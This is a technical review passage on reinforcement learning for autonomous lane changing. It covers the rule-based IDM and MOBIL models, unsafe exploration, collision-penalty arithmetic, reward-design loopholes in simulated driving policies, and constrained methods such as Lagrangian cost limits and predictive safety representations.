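# Safety and convergence of reinforcement learning for lane changing in autonomous driving

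## Lane changing as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Researchers have applied the method to automated driving since the 2010s, and highway lane changing is a standard test problem. The program decides when the vehicle should change lanes and often how fast it should drive. Most training takes place in traffic simulators because a vehicle that learns by trial and error will sometimes crash. The engineering problem is to prevent crashes, in training and on the road, and to get the learning to settle quickly and reliably on good driving.

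### The manoeuvre

The vehicle under the program's control is called the ego vehicle. In a lane change, at least four other vehicles matter: those ahead and behind in the current lane and in the target lane. The ego vehicle needs enough space in the target lane to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead and to give the vehicle behind room to slow down. For a few seconds it occupies both lanes, and a mistake about any of these neighbours can cause a collision. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Automated Lane Change Maneuvers* (Wang, Chan and de La Fortelle, 2018) cites a figure that lane changes cause around 10 percent of freeway crashes.

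Li, Yang and Pan (2021), in *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway*, used drone recordings of German highways to time lane changes by 2,905 cars and 433 heavy vehicles, from the start of the sideways movement to its end. Cars took 7.6 seconds on average to move left and 7.8 to move right; heavy vehicles took 8.3 and 8.5. Individual lane changes by cars ranged from 3.6 to 21.6 seconds. On urban streets, Ali, Sharma and Chen (2024), in *Investigating autonomous vehicle discretionary lane-changing execution behaviour*, found a mean of 7.6 seconds for Waymo's automated cars and 5.9 seconds for the human drivers around them. Published durations vary widely, partly because researchers mark the start and end of the movement differently.

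Drivers make a mandatory lane change to follow their route, for example to reach an exit or to leave a lane that ends. They make a discretionary lane change to gain speed or find better driving conditions. Most of the learning research concerns discretionary changes on highways, where the vehicle can always stay in its lane and loses only time by waiting.

### The rule-based alternative: IDM and MOBIL

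Traffic engineers had usable rules for lane changing well before anyone tried to learn them. The usual pair consists of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration, and MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), which decides when it changes lanes. The IDM dates from 2000, when Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce the kinds of congestion they had observed on German freeways. To find the acceleration $\dot v$, it starts from the maximum acceleration $a$ and subtracts one term for speed and one for the gap ahead:

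$$\dot v=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2,\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The constants are the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$, the desired time gap $T$, the gap at standstill $s_0$, and an exponent $\delta$, usually 4. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the vehicle accelerates towards $v_0$. In traffic it brakes once $s$ is small compared with the desired gap $s^*$, which grows with $\Delta v$. Treiber and Kesting (2010) explain in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* that the model is collision-free on a single lane because the formula yields braking well above $b$ in an emergency.

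MOBIL reuses these accelerations. It compares the present situation with the one just after a lane change, and it permits the change only if two inequalities hold:

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

$$\tilde a_c-a_c+p\left(\tilde a_n-a_n+\tilde a_o-a_o\right)>\Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The subscript $c$ stands for the vehicle that may change lanes, $n$ for its new follower and $o$ for its old one, and a tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The first inequality, the braking limit, requires that the new follower not have to brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$, which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, put at about 4 m/s². The second, the incentive condition, requires that the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus the followers' gains or losses weighted by a politeness factor $p$, exceed a threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$. The threshold prevents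 lane changes that offer only a marginal advantage.

MOBIL's braking limit requires a larger gap when the new follower is faster than the ego vehicle, without a separate rule for speed differences. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the new follower approaches at 30 m/s. With the values that Kesting and colleagues give for a normal driver, the IDM makes the follower brake at 4 m/s² if the gap is about 51 metres, so MOBIL forbids the change at any shorter gap. If both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the minimum gap is about 21 metres.

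Its simplicity is deliberate. Treiber and Kesting left out the driver's route planning and the preparatory stage, in which a driver speeds up or slows down to line up with a gap, and modelled only the decision to change now or stay. The pair remains in wide use. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, 2026)

 uses MOBIL as its model of highway lane changing, and *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses IDM and MOBIL to drive the surrounding traffic in its simulator. Learned policies thus often train among vehicles that obey the very rules they are meant to improve on.

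### Why learn the decision

MOBIL uses only the accelerations just before and just after a lane change, but the effects last much longer. *On the precise quantification of the impact* (2024) compared vehicle trajectories from Japan before and after single discretionary lane changes. The disturbance in the target lane lasted 23.8 seconds on average and affected about 5.6 vehicles. There are delayed effects on the ego vehicle too, since a lane that is faster now may leave it behind a truck half a minute later. Reinforcement learning addresses these delayed effects directly because it maximises reward summed over time.

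Other drivers also react to the ego vehicle. When it signals, the driver behind in the target lane may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can model all such responses explicitly. A learning program does not need such a model, provided that it can experience the responses in its simulator.

The third advantage is generality. *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2018) points out that IDM and MOBIL apply to highways, and that a road with oncoming traffic calls for a different method. In principle, the same learning algorithm can be used on different simulated roads. However, the resulting policy handles only the type of situation it was trained on, and its decisions depend on thousands of network weights instead of two inequalities.

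### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model lane changing as a Markov decision process. At each step the program observes a state $s$, chooses an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The process is Markov if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The policy, usually a neural network, maps states to actions.

A typical state lists the speed and lane of the ego vehicle and the relative positions and speeds of its neighbours. On a three-lane road, one leader and one follower per lane make six neighbours. Hoel and colleagues used eight neighbours and described each vehicle, including the ego vehicle, with three numbers, for a total of 27. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-lane system that tracks four neighbours and fills any empty place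 with an imaginary vehicle at the edge of perception range. Its simulator supplies exact positions, which real sensors could not provide.

Positions and speeds do not include the other drivers' intentions, so the Markov assumption holds only approximately. Some studies add past observations to compensate, but Hoel and colleagues found the latest observation alone sufficient in their simulation.

The actions are mostly discrete. Yan and colleagues use five: faster, keep speed, slower, lane left and lane right. The policy selects a target lane, and a conventional low-level controller steers the vehicle there. In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026), the policy decides once per second, and a lane change already under way continues until it is complete. Wang and colleagues instead let the learned policy control the turning motion,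 while a modified IDM handled speed and a separate module checked the gap.

### How the policy learns

The program tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ and one decision per second, a reward 24 seconds away keeps 79 percent of its value, so the delayed effects of a lane change still matter.

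One family of algorithms estimates the Q-value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Q-learning corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the highest Q-value in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. If a lane change leads to a state from which the vehicle usually gets stuck, repeated updates carry that state's low value back to the decision to change lanes.

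A table of Q-values would be impossibly large for 27 continuous inputs. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network and trains it to reduce the square of the difference in the bracket. To stabilize training, the algorithm stores past steps in a replay memory and learns from random samples of them. It also computes the better-informed estimate with an older copy of the network, which it updates only at intervals.

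To learn what other actions lead to, the program must sometimes explore, that is, take actions it does not rate best. DQN normally explores by the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Exploration can cause collisions because a random action can be a lane change into an occupied lane.

Policy-gradient algorithms skip the ranking of actions and adjust the action probabilities themselves. In the simplest version, which Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, describe, the network weights $\theta$ change after each step by

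$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken. Actions that preceded high returns become more likely. Returns vary a great deal from one drive to the next, so these updates are noisy, and a single bad one can wreck a good policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) reduces that danger by limiting how far each update can move the action probabilities. It explores by drawing its actions from those probabilities.

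### An early example: a truck among eight cars

The 2018 study by Hoel and colleagues set a pattern that later work still follows. In its simulation, a truck with a semitrailer, 16.5 metres long, drove on a three-lane highway among eight cars. Slower cars started ahead of it and faster ones behind, so the truck had to overtake while watching for traffic from the rear. The cars kept to their lanes and followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Each episode covered 800 metres, and a lane change took two to three seconds, whereas human truck drivers need eight.

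The truck received a reward of up to +1 per second, in proportion to the distance it covered. Each lane-change action carried a penalty of 1. A collision or leaving the road carried a penalty of 10 and ended the episode. Coming within one car length of another vehicle also carried a penalty of 10 but did not end the episode. The truck receives 0.8 per second behind a car at 20 m/s and 1 per second at its top speed of 25 m/s, so it needs at least five seconds at the higher speed to make up for the penalty of one lane change. The lane-change penalty was necessary because, without it, the policy kept outputting changes in opposite directions and the truck drove between two lanes.

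The researchers trained two versions of the agent with a form of DQN. One chose only the lane and left speed to the IDM, while the other chose both. They also compared a standard fully connected network with a convolutional one that processes every neighbouring vehicle with the same weights, so the order of the vehicles in the input makes no difference. Training ran for 2 million iterations, or about 23 days of driving at one decision per second, except that the fully connected network with speed control trained for 3 million. The share of random actions fell from 100 to 10 percent over the first 500,000 iterations.

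The performance index used to evaluate the policy multiplies the share of the episode that the truck completed by its speed relative to that of a truck controlled by IDM and MOBIL. A value above 1 means the policy did better than IDM and MOBIL.

| Policy controls | Network | Collision-free episodes | Performance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane only | Convolutional | 100% | 1.01 |
| Lane and speed | Convolutional | 100% | 1.10 |
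| Lane only | Fully connected | 98% | 0.98 |
| Lane and speed | Fully connected | 86% | 0.96 |

The fairest comparison with MOBIL is the first row, where the IDM controlled speed for both the learned policy and MOBIL, and the two performed equally well. The 10 percent gain in the second row came when the learned policy also controlled speed. Part of that gain may reflect stronger acceleration, since the policy could accelerate at 2 m/s² and the reference model at no more than 0.7 m/s². Even if an evaluation of 1,000 episodes, or 800 kilometres, has no collisions, the true rate could still be as high as about one collision in 330 episodes, at 95 percent confidence.

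The same algorithm also learned to overtake on a two-way road with oncoming cars, again without collisions in the evaluation. This supports the claim of generality, although the researchers trained a new policy for that road instead of transferring the old one.

Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues (2019) later argued in *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that cars which never change lanes are unrealistic, so they gave the surrounding vehicles both IDM and MOBIL. They also added random errors to the observations. Their DQN policy earned 99 percent of MOBIL's average reward with exact observations, 105 percent with errors of 5 percent, and 120 percent with errors of 15 percent. In 100 episodes at the 5 percent level, MOBIL had eight collisions and the DQN policy had none. A second policy, trained among cars that never changed lanes, earned 87, 75 and 58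 percent of MOBIL's reward in the same three tests.

The learned policy therefore did not outperform the rule-based MOBIL model when MOBIL had perfect information. It did better than MOBIL under noise, which it had been trained with and which MOBIL does not account for. The second policy's poor performance suggests that results from simple traffic, including those of 2018, may not carry over to traffic in which other vehicles change lanes. Truck research has since moved toward such traffic. *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surrounds its truck with 15 cars that follow the lane-change model of the traffic simulator SUMO.

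### Safety and stability as separate standards

Safety concerns collisions and dangerously small gaps, and it has to be judged both during training, while the policy still explores, and after training, when the policy is finished. A good result in one phase does not imply a good result in the other. Hoel and colleagues report collision-free evaluations, but the policy that also controlled speed had first learned to accelerate most of the time and ran into the cars ahead. Such crashes only waste computing time in a simulator, but they would rule the method out on a road.

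A safety figure also means little without a measure of progress. The lane-only policy with the convolutional network completed every evaluation episode without a collision after 100,000 iterations, because it had learned never to change lanes. It began to overtake when necessary only after about 600,000 iterations.

Stability applies to both learning and the resulting behaviour. A learning curve is stable if returns rise and then stay level instead of collapsing. Convergence means that returns and behaviour have settled, but a converged policy can still drive badly. For example, the fully connected network with speed control still collided in 14 percent of episodes, and extending its training to 20 million iterations made no difference.

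Results should also hold across random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a simulation's chance events and a network's initial weights. Hoel and colleagues trained each version with five seeds. The 2026 platooning study, *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, uses a single seed for all its randomness. Every method therefore faces the same 100 starting situations, which makes the comparison fair, but one seed is not enough to tell whether a second training run would produce an equally good policy. It might not, because collisions are rare and a few more or fewer of them can alter what a policy learns. Zhu and Zhao also found that changing the state, action or reward design, or merely tuning parameters, can produce substantially different driving policies.

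Finally, driving decisions should be steady. A policy that switches lanes back and forth may be useless to passengers and confusing to other drivers, even if it has a smooth learning curve and no collisions. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) lists frequent lane changes among the dangerous manoeuvres that purely learned policies can produce, and separately attributes slow convergence to unconstrained exploration. To address these problems, it turns MOBIL's preferences into probabilities for left, right and stay that guide a DQN.

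## Unsafe exploration and the limits of penalties

The epsilon-greedy rule selects random actions without regard to traffic, so any random lane change it selects may be dangerous. The frequency of these lane changes depends on the number of actions, the decision rate and $\epsilon$.

### Random lane changes per minute

Suppose the policy decides once a second among three lateral actions: left, stay and right. At $\epsilon=1$ every decision is random and two thirds are lane changes, so the vehicle receives about 40 random lane-change commands a minute. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the final value in the truck study by Hoel and colleagues, it still receives $60\times0.1\times\tfrac{2}{3}=4$ a minute. The trained lane-only policy in that study chose to change lanes in about 1 percent of its decisions, or 0.6 times a minute. Even late in training, random lane-change commands therefore outnumbered those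 the policy selected by more than six to one. The schedule produced roughly 280,000 random lane-change commands over the course of 2 million decisions.

Giving the policy control of speed changes which random actions it takes but doesn't make exploration safer. The second truck policy had six actions, including two lane changes and full braking at 9 m/s². At $\epsilon=1$, that means 20 random lane changes and 10 random emergency stops a minute. PPO explores more selectively because it tries lane changes less often once they have turned out badly. At the start of training, however, its action probabilities are nearly equal, so it again makes about 40 lane changes a minute.

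One bad command can commit the vehicle for several seconds. A lane change took two to three seconds in the truck simulation, and takes a car on a German highway more than seven. Cars approaching the truck from behind drove at up to 33.3 m/s, and the truck at up to 25 m/s. With both at top speed, a car would gain 17 to 25 metres on the truck during a simulated lane change, and about 63 metres during a real one of 7.6 seconds. A gap that is adequate when the command arrives can therefore close before the manoeuvre ends. Some simulators let the policy reverse the command a second later, but by then the vehicle may already occupy part of both lanes.

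Switching exploration off after training removes random commands, but the agent can still choose unsafe ones because the differences in Q-value that matter for safety are small. A truck that earns a reward of 0.8 per second indefinitely has a return of $0.8/(1-0.99)=80$. If a collision forfeits that return and adds a penalty of 10, a lane change with a 3 percent chance of collision lowers the expected return by 2.7. An estimation error of 4 percent is enough to hide this difference. Choosing the action with the highest estimate adds to the problem because it favours actions that the network overestimates. To reduce this bias, Hoel and colleagues used Double DQN, a variant that selects the action with one copy of the network and evaluates it with another.

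*How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) presents SafeDQN, a method that trains a second network solely to estimate the risk of a collision. In three highway scenarios, that network gave a high risk estimate to between 81 and 87 percent of the actions that led immediately to a crash. It missed the rest, even though the crashes came from the replay memory it was learning from.

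### The break-even risk of a lane change

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the vehicle crashes. The penalty's effect depends on the other rewards and penalties. The truck, for example, receives up to 1 per second for speed and loses 1 for each lane change and 10 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.99.

Suppose a lane change would let the truck drive 1.25 m/s faster for the next minute. That raises the reward by 0.05 per second, which is worth

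$$0.05\times\frac{1-0.99^{60}}{1-0.99}\approx 2.3$$

After the lane-change penalty, 1.3 remains. If the truck crashes, it loses this gain, the 80 of future reward it would have earned by staying in its lane, and another 10. The lane change stops paying once the collision probability exceeds

$$p^{*}=\frac{2.26-1}{80+2.26+10}\approx 1.4\%$$

The figure of 80 is based on an endless road. Episodes in the study lasted only 800 metres, but the researchers left the last step of each successful episode out of the replay memory, so the policy learned as if the drive continued.

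A risk of 1.4 percent is very high for a single manoeuvre. A policy that changed lanes once every 100 seconds, each time at just under the break-even risk, would crash about once every two hours. Raising the penalty has a limited effect because most of the loss from a collision is forfeited reward. A penalty of 100 only halves the break-even risk, to 0.7 percent, and a penalty of 1,000 lowers it to 0.12 percent. Lowering it to one collision in 100,000 lane changes would require a penalty of about 126,000, and rare penalties that large make returns so variable that learning suffers.

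### Too cautious or too fast

By the same arithmetic, an early policy may never change lanes. At first the network cannot tell a safe gap from an unsafe one, so it gives all lane changes roughly their average value. Random lane changes in traffic fail far more often than once in 70 attempts, and in an outside lane one of the two lane-change commands steers the truck off the road. Changing lanes therefore has a lower average value than staying, so the lane-only truck policy at first kept to its lane. It recovered because continued exploration produced successful lane changes, from which the network learned to recognise safe gaps.

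Recovery is not certain. *DriveMind* (2025) includes a baseline whose only reward was −1 for a collision. A PPO agent trained on it settled at a speed near zero, which is optimal for that reward. Another baseline also rewarded progress but weighted collisions most heavily, and it drove comfortably but often too cautiously. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes how, in simulations that let vehicles drive on after a collision, penalties can accumulate early in training until the network's estimates of future reward become too low. The proposed remedy is enough exploration for the vehicles to experience good outcomes too.

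If the penalty is too small, the policy drives faster but crashes more. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), highway vehicles that first received a high reward for speed accelerated constantly and soon crashed. After the researchers changed the reward, the vehicles learned to change lanes to survive longer, but when the road was empty they switched endlessly between two or three lanes. The researchers had to add a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

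Reward functions that score crashing above staying parked are common in the literature. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions to compare a vehicle that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine functions for which they could do the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. The truck's reward does the same. At full speed, the truck collects 16 in the first 400 metres and loses 10 in the crash, whereas a parked truck collects nothing.

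Knox and colleagues then added a third outcome, a successful trip, and calculated how often a vehicle could crash before it would earn more reward by staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, that crash rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply, but the others were meant for driving research.

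Knox and colleagues discuss a reasonable defence of lenient penalties. An untrained policy is too dangerous to drive, so an algorithm with a realistic penalty may correctly learn not to move, and then never improve. They propose fixing the penalty at its proper value in the task definition and phasing it in during training, or starting with a policy that already drives tolerably. The designer must then find a schedule or starting policy that works, and the vehicle still crashes while the penalty is low.

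### Penalties that act before a crash

Another weakness of a collision penalty is that it does not distinguish a near miss from a wide berth. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested this on a robot-control task in which the policy had to steer past pillars whose exact size it could not observe. Raising the penalty to 25 and 50 times its original value, with ten training runs each, widened the clearance only partially and unreliably. A reward term that took effect near the pillars, before any contact, produced a safety margin in every run. The experiments could not rule out that a still larger penalty would work equally well, though it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

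Driving researchers use similar terms, called dense penalties because they apply at many steps instead of only at a crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several, including rewards for time headway and penalties for short time to collision. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed, and time to collision is the same gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, its headway is 1.2 seconds and its time to collision is 6 seconds.

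Ran, Liang and Liu (2025), in *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles*, applied the idea to lane changes on a simulated five-lane highway. Their first DQN policy received rewards only for speed and comfort. The second also received −10 for a collision, −5 for a lane change that left a gap of less than one second to the vehicle ahead, and +2 for one that left a larger gap. Over 600 training episodes, collisions fell from 168 to 43, and the share of unsafe lane changes per episode fell from about 60 to 10 percent.

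This is a large improvement, but the comparison is with a policy for which the only consequence of crashing was the loss of later reward. The comparison also does not separate the effects of the gap term and the collision penalty. The remaining 43 collisions still amount to one for every 14 episodes. The policy's inputs include the vehicles ahead in each lane but none behind, so it could not learn to leave room for a particular car approaching from behind in the target lane.

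Every dense reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. Time to collision is infinite when two vehicles travel at the same speed, even if the gap is only five metres, so a penalty based on it alone permits tailgating. A car can collect a bonus for each collision-free step while parked. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, penalises both short times to collision and speeds below 1 m/s, the latter to keep the policy from learning to stop and wait. Ran and colleagues limited the bonus for a safe lane change to +2, the most that the vehicle can earn from speed and comfort together in one step, because a higher bonus could encourage unnecessary lane changes.

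*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a less obvious loophole in Roach, an earlier driving policy with a widely used reward. Roach earned reward for matching a desired speed, which was zero at a red light. In some training runs it learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing still at a red light earned full reward without any risk of collision. In most runs it eventually stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching a green light. The reward design also forced lane changes at points set by a route planner, because an episode ended if the vehicle strayed 3.5 metres from the planned lane. Roach often changed lanes there without stopping and hit vehicles approaching in the target lane.

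Their replacement rewards only the percentage of the route completed. Lesser violations such as speeding reduce that reward by a factor, and a collision ends the episode and subtracts one point. Waiting earns nothing, which closes the traffic-light loophole. Policies trained on 10 million samples, with the better batch size for each reward, scored 38 with the new reward and 34 with the old one on a scale that combines route completion with deductions for infractions. The gain is modest given the spread between runs. Under the parked-car test, however, the new reward also gives more for crashing halfway, which earns 49 points, than for staying put. The researchers deliberately kept the final penalty small so that an untrained policy would not lose reward by starting to drive.

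### Cost limits and the Lagrange multiplier

Instead of guessing a penalty, a designer can state how much danger is acceptable and let the algorithm find the penalty that achieves it. The framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. In addition to the reward, each step produces a cost $c_t$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ among those that respect a cost limit $d$:

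$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

In an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. The first is better in ordinary reinforcement learning, which sets no limit on cost, but only the second is admissible if the cost limit is 8.

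Most algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which converts cost into lost reward. The policy maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$, and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+K\left[J_C(\pi)-d\right]\right)$$

At any moment, $\lambda$ works like a fixed penalty, but it rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, at a rate set by $K$.

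The multiplier $\lambda$ responds late. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 episodes and the policy has five. With $K=1$, each update adds 0.04, so raising $\lambda$ by 10 takes 250 updates. SafeDQN updates its multiplier every 2,000 steps, so this increase would take half a million steps, with collisions above the limit throughout.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why the delay also causes oscillation. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it rises as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. By then the penalty is larger than necessary, and the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, by which point the multiplier is too low to prevent another overshoot. It therefore lags the cost by a quarter of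 a cycle. Proofs that such methods converge to a policy within the limit assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and this slow adjustment allows many violations along the way.

Updating the multiplier faster is only a partial solution. In simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, Stooke and colleagues found that a large $K$ removed the oscillations but lowered the return, because the penalty swung between extremes. They adopted a better rule from control engineering that adds two terms. One is proportional to the current violation and acts at once, and the other responds to rising cost before the limit is breached. The proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of $K$ in all four robot tasks for which they compared this total. Oscillation remains a problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian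 Methods* (2026) aims to reduce it during training with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

Schmidt and colleagues tested a cost limit with SafeDQN, whose policy chooses lanes and target speeds. They set the limit at 0.001 collisions per episode and ran six scenarios in the simulator SUMO. To make the traffic difficult, they had a random vehicle ahead brake hard every three seconds. The selected policies had no crashes in five scenarios. In the sixth, ordinary highway driving, they crashed in 18 percent of episodes, 180 times the limit. PPO with a fixed penalty crashed in 20 percent of episodes in that scenario.

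The five clean results also need qualification. The researchers selected policies from the points in each training run with the lowest crash rates and tested each in 100 episodes, which is too few to verify a limit of one in 1,000. On the merging task, SafeDQN had no crashes but a return of only 5, compared with 45 for PPO, which crashed in 2 percent of episodes. The failure on the open highway may be related to false alarms, since only about a fifth of the actions that the risk network rated as dangerous there led immediately to a crash, compared with 88 percent or more in the other scenarios.

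The settings also limited how far the multiplier could adapt. It started at 100 with $K=1$. A crash rate of 18 percent raises it by about 0.18 per update, or at most 180 over all of training. Without crashes, it falls by only 0.001 per update. In practice, it was closer to a fixed penalty than the method's description suggests.

### Why an average limit permits collisions

Even an algorithm that fully meets its cost limit can allow crashes, because the limit applies to an average. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, a policy that causes 10 collisions in 1,000 episodes satisfies it, even if those collisions were avoidable. The policy may risk them to drive faster, just as it takes risks below the break-even point under a fixed penalty.

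Discounting loosens the limit further. At $\gamma=0.99$ and one decision per second, a collision 100 seconds ahead counts as 0.37 of a collision. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by limiting the undiscounted cost per episode, which is possible when episodes have a fixed length. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a vehicle violates a safety condition at particular steps while its total cost stays below the limit. A single multiplier for all states is poorly suited to preventing such violations.

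Setting the limit to zero would match the goal of no collisions, but the multiplier could then never decrease. It would rise with every collision and grow without bound if collisions never stopped.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) replaces the average with a budget that applies to every drive. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, and once the budget is used up, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. As that penalty grows towards infinity, the best policy stays within budget with probability one, provided that such a policy exists. Real algorithms must use a finite penalty, so they only approximate this result. In lane changing, if only collisions count against the budget, it remains intact until the crash and gives the policy no warning. It becomes useful if smaller events, such as short gaps, also reduce it.

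### Predicting violations: a test on Waymo and nuPlan data

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) warns the policy of danger by training a second network to forecast how many steps remain before the next safety violation. After each of the vehicle's drives, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps that passed before a violation, and the network learns from these labels. The policy receives the forecast, a set of probabilities for different time ranges, along with its normal observations. The cost limit and the learning algorithm stay the same. The method did well on standard safety benchmarks, both in violations during training and in the amount of experience it needed.

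Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested whether this carries over to traffic recorded on real roads. They took 5,000 training and 1,000 test scenarios each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, and rebuilt them in a simulator with vehicles that react to the ego vehicle. The policy controlled steering and acceleration directly. Colliding or leaving the road added a cost of 2 per step. They trained five constrained algorithms with and without the forecast, for 3.84 million steps and with four random seeds. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-PID use a multiplier, and TRPO-PID has the control rule of Stooke and colleagues. CPO, OnCRPO and P3O build the limit into the policy update in different ways.

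The table shows the share of scenarios in which the vehicle reached its destination and the mean cost per scenario, each first without the forecast and then with it.

| Algorithm | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost | nuPlan: success | nuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
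| OnCRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

With the forecast, four of the five algorithms had lower costs on the Waymo scenarios, and four reached the destination more often. On nuPlan, only P3O improved on both measures. PPO-Lagrangian became safer but completed fewer trips, TRPO-PID completed more trips but its cost doubled, and OnCRPO got worse on both. CPO succeeded somewhat less often on both datasets, which Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute to excessive caution.

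The statistically significant improvements have reported effect sizes $r$ between 0.65 and 0.86, and values above 0.5 are conventionally considered large. Here $r$ measures how consistently the paired results favour one version, not how much safety improves. PPO-Lagrangian's rise from 81 to 90 percent success on Waymo has an $r$ of 0.85. If the formula counted all 1,000 scenarios, $r$ could not exceed about 0.3 for such a rise, so it appears to count only those in which the outcome changed. The tests also compare scenarios, not training runs, so they cannot show whether a new training run would bring the same benefit.

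Considerable danger remains. The lowest mean cost in the table is 1.15, while the recorded human drives, replayed in the simulator, had mean costs of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. Lane changes were not tested separately. The reward favoured following the recorded route and penalised distance from the centre of the lane.

The forecast helped more clearly when random noise was added to the simulated distance sensor. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise, whereas CPO with the forecast stayed below 3 at every level tested. Results were mixed again when policies were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. With the forecast, the success rate of CPO trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan rose from 79 to 83 percent, and its cost fell from 2.13 to 0.86. P3O's cost also fell on the same transfer, from 3.23 to 1.79, but its success rate dropped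 from 75 to 56 percent.

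## Why training is slow or unstable

### Rare accidents and the variance of the return

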